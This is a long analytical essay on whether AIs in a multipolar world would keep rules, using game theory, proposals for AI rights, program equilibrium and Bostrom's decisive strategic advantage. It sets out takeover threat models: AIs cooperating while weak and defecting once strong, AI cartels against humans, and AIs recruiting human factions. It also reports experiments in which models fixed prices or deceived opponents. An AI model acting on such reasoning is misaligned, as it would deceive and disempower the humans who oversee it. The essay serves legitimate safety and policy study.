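Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt any of this now. In 2018 he said there was no overlap between the technologies serious people found credible and those that are physically possible. He suggested starting with milder versions that officials could discuss without embarrassment, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system. Unofficial groups could then draft agreements acceptable to institutions as different as the US military and the Chinese Communist Party.

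Drexler expects that reality will eventually give a "hard shove" that discredits existing policies, and leaders would then need an alternative quickly. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that analysts can prepare one while their governments are still competing, without first asking leaders to endorse it. An outside guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, calls this approach "strategic judo" because it relies on interests the parties already have.

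This preparation takes few resources compared with an arms race, and it would be useful even if only some of Drexler's predictions came true. But it depends on the shove leaving both sides uncertain about who would win. If the shove comes from one country discovering that it is far ahead, that country may estimate its chance of failure at below 8%.

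## Why a powerful agent would keep the rules

Premise 5 is that no agent or coalition becomes strong enough to break the framework. Suppose some AIs are much stronger than others, but none could defeat all the rest combined. A strong AI could still rob weaker parties one at a time. Whether it does will depend largely on how it expects the others to react.

### Dealing with the same party again

Imagine that one AI runs a power station and another runs a data centre. Each day they are supposed to swap electricity for computing time, and no court will punish either for failing to deliver. If both deliver, each gains 3. If only one delivers, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains 1. Whatever the other does on a given day, each gains more that day by cheating, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

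Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each AI delivers until the other cheats, and then never delivers to it again. Let w be the weight an AI gives to tomorrow's gains compared with today's. It is lower if the AI is impatient or thinks the dealings may end. Delivering every day is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + ..., which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating is worth 5 today and 1 on every later day, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Delivering is at least as good if

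w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At a weight of 0.9, delivering is worth 30 and cheating 14. At 0.25, delivering is worth 4 and cheating about 5.3.

A selfish AI will keep a bargain if it cares enough about the future and both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. If both know which day is the last, both will cheat that day. They then have nothing to lose by cheating the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so they will cheat from the first.

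The victim also has to notice the cheating. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the victim detects only half of all cheating, and to 0.91 if it detects a tenth. This is a problem for humans dealing with a superintelligence that is good at hiding what it does.

Finally, retaliation deters an AI only if the AI loses enough from it. If an AI could make 2.9 a day without its human partner, it loses only 0.1 a day when she stops dealing with it, and the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.9), or about 0.95. If it loses nothing when humans stop dealing with it, because it has no use for their trade or has a decisive strategic advantage, they can't deter it this way at all. Humans may therefore need other AIs to punish on their behalf, for example by refusing to deal with anyone who robs a human.

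### Law that AIs need among themselves

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason why AIs might keep the rules. In a blog post that Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes and recommends, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A pensioner who moves to Spain has few skills to sell. She needs the Spanish to leave her savings alone, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson wants robots that are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He expects that if they keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, humans' "retirement income" will buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

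The argument depends on that condition. AIs with different goals would need rules about who owns what, and it could be awkward to exclude humans from the protection of those rules, especially if AIs had lent people money.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions a historical case that supports Hanson here. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Anyone who had lent money to an arrested merchant lost it, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

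But the Inquisition went on doing it for a long time, and other legal systems have excluded people with little apparent harm to insiders. In 1854, California's Supreme Court overturned a white man's murder conviction because the witnesses against him were Chinese, ruling that Chinese people could not testify against white people. The state's courts continued to settle disputes between white people. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans more easily than Californians could sort people by race.

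An AI that joins in robbing humans has reason to worry that it could be robbed next. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, the AIs divide that share in proportion to what each already has, and the precedent this sets adds a probability p that any given AI will later lose everything. The robbery then raises an AI's expected wealth only if p is less than h. An AI would accept nearly a 50% risk of becoming a later victim if humans own half of all wealth, but less than a 1% risk if they own 1%.

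Precedent protects humans better when they have little worth taking, so plans such as Inheritance Day that would make everyone rich would weaken that protection. Precedent also does little to restrain an AI that expects always to be among the robbers.

### Property and contracts for AIs

While Hanson discusses the law that AIs would keep, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, ask what law humans should offer them. An AI is currently property, so its owner may delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will side with the owner. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has a reason to resist, which gives the owner a reason to act first.

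Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AIs. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. "Ignore" means pursuing one's own goals. The AIs' payoff is listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

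Humans and AIs each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening AIs with punishment doesn't change this, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

Humans could promise not to delete AIs while still making them work. In the game, this means humans give up some of the 5,000 they would get from a one-sided attack, so that AIs would rather obey than fight. AIs need at least 1,000, and humans must keep at least 3,000 or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. Both minimums can be met if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that AIs would believe the promise, since humans would gain by breaking it.

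One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce payment for one vaccine, but no court could enforce a treaty against all-out war, because the winner could abolish the court.

Salib and Goldstein give each small deal the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 from the electricity example. A court that makes cheats pay compensation reduces the payoff for cheating from 5 to 2, so both sides prefer to deliver and gain 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have got by attacking.

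This calculation gives a gain in the distant future the same weight as one today. If the AI instead gives each deal w times the weight of the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3/(1 − w), which reaches 5,000 only if w is at least 0.9994. Below that, no number of deals is enough, so Salib and Goldstein's claim that discounting the future would, in general, only increase the number needed is wrong in this case. With one deal a day, the AI could discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace. With one a week, the limit is about 3%. The argument is therefore much stronger if humans and AIs trade often, or if each deal is worth more compared with the spoils of war.

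The model also assumes that trade ends when one side wins. An AI that defeated humanity could still trade with other AIs, so it would lose only what it gained from trading with humans, which might be very little. Salib and Goldstein concede that the incentives they describe fail for an AI that can win with almost no losses and has no use for human work. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for both to be true.

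Rights don't guarantee peace even in the model, because attacking is still each side's best response if it expects the other to attack. The more peaceful trade is worth, the less trust is needed. If trade is worth 5,001 to an AI, it should choose peace only if it is at least 99.9% sure that humans will do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting rights would itself show AIs that humans mean to cooperate.

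### Rights and a shifting balance

AIs could also use their property to become stronger. Mowshowitz's worry that AIs would end up with most of the capital applies here. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons or political influence. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves without supervision, and would deny them full privacy. Regulators might be able to demand a copy of an AI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

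These limits seem sensible for human safety, but they don't fit well with Foresight's proposal that an AI's mind should be inside its own boundary. An AI might accept inspection in return for legal rights, but its agreement would hardly count as consent if the only alternative were deletion.

AIs that are growing more powerful can give humans a reason to start a war. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects to get 40% by fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. Now suppose everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning to reach 90% within ten years. The AIs could then expect 72% from a war and humans 8%, so a peaceful deal would leave humans with somewhere between 8% and 28%. Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight now for an expected 40%.

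Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids this trap by creating new wealth. That can work if trade creates enough wealth. Humans who expect to end up with 28% of total wealth do better by waiting if the total grows by more than 43% in the meantime. If they expect only 8%, it has to grow more than fivefold.

### Coalitions

Repeated dealing can keep two AIs honest with each other, but it can also help them collude against someone else. Like the electricity bargain, a price-fixing cartel lasts because each member expects to lose future profits if it breaks the agreement.

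Suppose two AIs each have 45% of the world's strength, humans have 10%, and any group with more than half can take what it likes from the rest. Any two of the three can win together, so each AI needs the humans as much as it needs the other AI. If the AIs plan to divide everything equally, humans can offer one of them 60% to change sides. The other AI can then make a better offer, so humans have some bargaining power but no security.

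Now suppose that five AIs have 18% each and humans still have 10%. Any three AIs can win without human help, while two AIs plus the humans have only 46%. The humans never make the difference between winning and losing, so no AI has a reason to seek their support. So a multipolar world with more AIs can be worse for humans, though one with very few is closer to domination by a single AI.

Counting AIs can also be misleading. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of an AI that have identical goals and can coordinate are best treated as one decision-maker. If the five AIs were copies of this kind, they would count as one agent with 90% of the world's strength.

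Human conspiracies often fail because someone takes a better offer or talks to the police. AIs might be able to rule this out in advance by showing one another how they make decisions.

### Agents that read each other's code

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. A simple earlier design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation. The paper considers a program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise.

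When two such programs meet, they cooperate, as long as the maximum length is large enough. This takes only one meeting, with no court or threat of later retaliation. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, and when Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science students and staff, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the programs would cheat.

The programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A short enough proof that both programs cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

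The same logic can also lead programs to cheat. If two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will cheat, both find such a proof and cheat. A program that cheats unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate does better with others of the same design, and no opponent can exploit it.

Designers could protect humans by programming AIs to cooperate only with agents that provably respect human boundaries. Any AI that robbed a human would then lose its AI partners, a punishment humans couldn't impose alone. But designers could equally program AIs to cooperate only with agents that provably join a cartel against humans. Each member could check that the others would refuse a better offer, so humans could no longer break up the cartel by bribing one of them.

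Humans have a further disadvantage because nobody can hand over the source code of a human brain. The program that Critch and colleagues describe doesn't reward partners whose code is too complex to analyse, even if they would have cooperated. A person could let a simple, readable program make certain payments for her, but other agents could rely on it only for what she had put under its control. Human organisations can partly make up for this by opening their rules and records to inspection.

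None of this is practical for today's leading AIs. Their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove that such a system will cooperate. The simple proof search in the paper would also take far too long, and Critch and colleagues leave open whether a better one could run on an ordinary computer. Even then, each agent would need to know that the code it had read was the code the other was running, which requires hardware that both trust.

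### What AI agents have done in experiments

Some current models respond to the prospect of future dealings much as the theory predicts, but others don't. In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models punished cheats and exploited opponents who were too trusting, while OpenAI's mostly cooperated. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a weight of 0.25 on future rounds, Google's model almost stopped cooperating. OpenAI's kept cooperating and did badly.

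The same year, Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tested models in games between programs with readable code. Some of the programs the models wrote cooperated and others deceived their opponents, so readable code alone was not enough to ensure honesty.

Models also collude in simulated markets. In February 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running a vending-machine business, had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. In the *Institutional AI* market experiments, sellers colluded severely in half of the ungoverned runs. Monitoring and sanctions cut this to about 6%, while telling the sellers not to collude made no reliable difference. However, the sellers had no way to overthrow the enforcer.

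These simulated cartels raised prices for customers, but the simulations were not designed to test whether AIs would band together against humans as such. Some evidence suggests that AIs might favour one another without any agreement. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between items, such as products, described by humans or by other language models. The models preferred the AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. Preferring a certain style of writing is not collusion, but AI buyers with that preference would send business to AI sellers.

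## Decisive strategic advantage

The AI at the power station keeps its bargains because other agents can punish it for breaking them. Premise 5 fails if one agent becomes too strong for any other to punish. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls this a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. An agent that used such a lead to end all competition would become a singleton.

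The lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on what technology everyone else has. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler may have to withstand every later attack. A world that nobody can dominate therefore isn't necessarily safe, since an AI without a decisive strategic advantage could still kill most of humanity and wreck itself in the process.

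### When punishment stops working

Most people obey the law partly because they would otherwise lose their jobs, friends or freedom. An AI that had ordinary dealings with society might behave well for the same reasons, and Bostrom discusses this *social integration* as one way to control it. But he thinks this works only while others have the power to reward and punish the AI. He also doubts that an AI would grow fond of its neighbours as a child does, since many kinds of agent have reason to protect their existing goals from change.

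*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book, mentions Hanson's contrary view that shared institutions matter more than shared values. People do trust neighbours whose values they know little about, but they can also call the police. The police could not protect them from a neighbour who was stronger than the police.

Suppose an AI gets 3 units of value per period from trade. A successful takeover would give it 10 per period from then on, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If the chance of success is p, an attempt has an expected value of 10p per period, so the AI expects to gain more from attacking than from trading once p exceeds 30%.

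Better trade raises that threshold. If trade were worth 6, the AI would need a chance above 60%. Punishing failed attempts raises it too. If the AI loses L in every period after a failed attempt, attacking is better than trading only when p is greater than (3 + L)/(10 + L). That is about 53% when L is 5 and 93% when L is 90. Harsher punishments push the threshold closer to 100%, but it never reaches 100%, so no punishment deters an AI that is certain to win.

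The test assumes that the AI cares only about its average result. Humans are usually more cautious. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but did not try to conquer the world with them. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from the same reading group, disagreed about whether it could have done so. One pointed out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Another said that a country might refuse an even gamble between ruling the world and being ruined, while an AI might accept it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says Bostrom holds a similar view, that many of the things that stop people from using a decisive advantage don't apply to AIs.

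Miller, Peterson and Duettmann accept much of this, and warn in their book that voluntary cooperation can break down once one entity is nearly as large as the rest of the world. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about how likely people are to prevent this. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues shared his expectation of a sudden rise, but still hoped that people could spread the technology among many parties first. In their later book, they expect that technologies may continue to arrive gradually as long as the players can hold each other in check, which Bostrom doubts.

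An AI's good behaviour while it is weak doesn't show that it will keep cooperating once it is strong. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over if it tries this year and a 60% chance if it tries next year. An attempt now has an expected value of 2 a year. If it waits, it gets 3 from trade this year and can then make an attempt with an expected value of 6 a year. It will therefore keep all its agreements for now, even if it intends to break them later, and its record will look the same as an honest AI's.

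Bostrom considers a restraint that needs no rival of equal strength. Engineers could build an AI to want certain secret numbers, which they would hand over one at a time and destroy if it rebelled. The first would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on. If rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next number, and cooperating carried less than a 1% risk, the AI would always cooperate. But a strong enough AI might steal the numbers, or doubt that its owners would keep their word. The method also requires engineers to build the desire into the AI, as they would have to do with risk aversion.

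An AI with modest wants might hold back even after gaining a decisive advantage because, as Bostrom suggests, it could suspect it was in a computer simulation whose owners reward good behaviour. A paperclip maximiser would probably care less about this possibility, since it could make few real paperclips from inside a simulation. It is hard to see how anyone could check beforehand that an AI would reason this way.

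### How leads grow

Two equally strong agents soon become unequal if one grows slightly faster. If A doubles in strength every four months and B every five, then in five years A doubles 15 times and B 12 times, which makes A 2³ = 8 times as strong as B.

A still has to contend with all the other agents combined. If there are nine agents like B, A has 8/17 of the total, or about 47%, after five years. It overtakes their combined total between three and four months later.

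A might grow faster because it has more chips or because it is less scrupulous. An agent that asks for consent, pays for everything it uses and waits for humans to check its work will often grow more slowly than one that does as little of this as it can get away with. Competition could therefore favour the agents least committed to the framework.

A lead of the same length can also matter more when growth speeds up. If A and B both double in strength every four months and A is three months ahead, A is always about 1.7 times as strong as B. If AI research then speeds up until both double every month, a three-month lead makes A eight times as strong.

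Bostrom gives an example in which two projects overlap and one still wins. Each needs a year to get from human-level AI to a strong superintelligence, and one starts six months before the other. Progress is slow for the first nine months and fast for the last three. The leader finishes in month 12 and its rival won't begin the fast part until month 15, so the leader has three months to disable the rival.

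A six-month lead would not be unusual. Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the first person in space, and found gaps of about one month to five years. Rivals would have time to close any of these gaps if AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, but if it took weeks, nearly all of them would be long enough for the leader to finish alone.

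### Routes to dominance

Bostrom worries most that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through rapid self-improvement. He treats an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. In one illustration, human researchers put in constant effort and each improvement makes the next one easier, so the AI's ability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as the humans do, its ability takes 7.5 months to double and just under 18 months to grow a thousandfold.

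Bostrom offers the equations only as an illustration. They give an infinite result at 18 months, so they must stop being true before then. The explosion depends on improvements getting easier to find. If they got harder quickly enough, an AI could do all of its own research and still improve slowly. The need for new chips and long experiments could also slow it down.

AI companies now say the process has begun. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make that estimate, and people still supervised the work. These figures suggest AI is adding a lot of effort, but they don't show whether progress is getting easier or harder.

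A company could also outgrow its rivals without any sudden jump, though it would have to grow a great deal. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even at 10,000 times, it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal theirs. He saw little reason to treat AI as a special case unless change was rapid and surprising.

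His starting point now looks too small, because the leading AI companies are dozens of times bigger than that team. A company 50 times that team's size would need to grow only 200-fold to have the same effect. Another reader argued that a project wouldn't need half of the world economy, since controlling the right part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Bostrom adds that human organisations become less efficient as they grow, partly because employees have their own aims and may sell secrets to competitors. An AI whose parts all had the same goals would avoid some of these problems.

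Several AIs could reach dominance by colluding, or an AI could recruit humans. Readers of the 2014 post argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire after arriving with a few hundred men. Sceptics answered that disease did much of the damage and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI would have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advises one faction and somehow ends up in charge. This seems a better model than a war between humans and robots, because it requires much less of the AI.

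People who control AIs could also seize power for themselves. Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a superintelligence strong enough to give a state military dominance abroad would give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a more detailed case in a 2025 paper on coups, arguing that AIs that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to one person, perhaps secretly, if that person had influenced their training.

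Capability security offers little protection against a coup by someone who already controls the military's AIs. If a general holds the only reference that commands an army of robots, the robots will obey her, and a verified kernel will stop anyone else from taking control. Designers could require several people's approval for each order, but they would have to do so before she had the army. Such a coup needs only AIs good enough to replace soldiers and officials, so it could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

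### How close the competition is

So far, no developer has pulled far ahead in public. OpenAI's GPT-4 had no clear rival for about a year after its release in March 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since overtaken one another several times. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025, it scored 154, three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The top score was rising by about 15 points a year, so Google's lead was equal to two to three months of progress. By September 2026, OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra.

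Models that anyone can download have also stayed fairly close to the best models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by about three months on average, and AISI later put them four to seven months behind, based on security tests. These gaps are short compared with those in Bostrom's six races.

They are only partly reassuring. Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and a company may use a stronger one internally for months before releasing it. The index also measures how capable a model is, not how many copies its owner can run, and downloading an excellent model doesn't provide the data centre needed to run many copies.

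Followers also learn a lot by reading leaders' research and studying their products. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist sheltered from the wind by the rider in front. A cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a follower could similarly fall further behind if the leader stopped publishing or moved to methods nobody else understood. The close race of the past few years may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the leader kept its best systems secret.

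A balance among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect humans. Peterson and her co-authors quote Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad one, just as most humans would unite against a supervillain. But humans would unite because a supervillain threatens them all, and AIs might not see a threat to humans as a threat to themselves.

Ten AIs could stay equal to one another while humans lost almost all their influence. Suppose humans start with half of the world's strength and the AIs split the other half equally. Each AI's strength doubles every four months, while human strength grows by 3% a year. After two years, the AIs are 64 times as strong as before and the human share is below 2%. The AIs are still equal and none has a decisive strategic advantage, but humans can no longer defend themselves without help from some of them.

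### Attacking before a rival wins

A political scientist in the discussion of *Superintelligence 13* complained that people who write about how "we" will control AI forget that politics always includes "them". A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may not wait to find out how the rival will use it. Bostrom thought a powerful state might try to acquire a foreign AI project by theft, kidnapping or conquest, and might destroy it if that failed.

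Supporters of the Foresight proposal treat this *first-strike instability* as a danger separate from the AI itself. They point out that if enough people believe in a superintelligence, a country could start a war to stop it even if nobody can build it.

Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate the world. It could prevent this with a limited attack, but it expects to lose 20 when the rival retaliates. Attacking makes sense if the state thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival will dominate, even if the real chance is zero. If the attack had only a 50% chance of stopping the rival, the threshold would rise to 40%. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has a reason to hurry, hide its work or attack first.

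Katzke and Futerman use this instability to criticise calls for the United States to race for superintelligence. In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended an effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of a race usually argue that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but reply that China and Russia would then have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional bombs, hoping that the war stayed small.

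In their view, a state can race without much risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Rivals are unlikely to misunderstand the stakes if the argument for racing is as obvious as its supporters think, and they would probably notice such an enormous project. A rival that expects to win may be less inclined to attack, but then the race is close and the first state can't be confident of winning it.

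They add that gradual progress would let other countries keep up, so only very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage. Developers would also be most likely to lose control of the system during very fast progress, so a state that won the race could be conquered by its own AI.

In Drexler's payoff table, a state scores 100 for dominating a peaceful rival and 95 for mutual defence, so each state is tempted to race. Katzke and Futerman in effect deny that winning is worth more than mutual restraint. If they are right, each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same, which they call a *trust dilemma*. Trust is still hard to establish, but neither state has to give up something it wants. This conclusion depends on leaders believing the risks, and a leader who is confident of keeping control of the AI will still think winning is worth a race.

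### Deterrence by sabotage

Peterson and her co-authors want to make a takeover impossible for anyone, so that no one has a reason to strike first. Their book recommends separating competition in intelligence from the ability to use that intelligence violently. Companies could keep building smarter systems while secure software protected computers and active shields protected everything else.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more threatening arrangement in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin by spying on it and covertly corrupting the training of its models. If that failed, they could attack the power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort,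 bomb the data centres themselves. The three called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers. To keep it stable, they recommended making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities.

Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects has the advantage of not requiring the world to replace its software first. But critics, including the researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that it would work as nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project approaches dominance gradually, so a rival might not know when to act. Sabotage may only delay a project that has copies of its models elsewhere, and the target might retaliate. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have replied that deterrence has never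 needed perfect information or exact red lines. That is true, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes, so a mistake about timing matters much more.

The two remedies also conflict. The milder forms of sabotage work only because data centres are insecure. If owners moved them to verified kernels and trustworthy chips, rivals would find it harder to spy on a project or corrupt its training, and their remaining option would be to bomb it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous models, so they need security good enough to stop terrorists but not foreign governments. Anyone using sabotage to buy time for the Foresight plan would have to secure the big AI data centres last.

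Both remedies are meant to prevent concentration of power, but neither fully does. Bostrom counts a strong set of global norms as a singleton if it includes effective means of enforcing itself, and an active shield with an effective monopoly of force fits that description. Its supporters can answer that no single party would control it, which matters a great deal as long as the watchers remain independent. Deterrence keeps power divided between states, but it does not stop a government from using AI against its own citizens, or protect anyone once an AI is too strong or too widely copied to sabotage.

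States could instead agree to slow down. In the essay that described self-improvement, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and, eventually, cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. If only the leaders slow down, others catch up, which helps to keep power divided, but if the slowdown lasts long enough, a less careful developer takes the lead.

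Countries would need a way to check that others were keeping such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Inspectors have had most success with weapons that have these two features. But today's most capable models come from companies that sell them to the public and use them to develop the next ones, so an inspector might find it very hard to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product.
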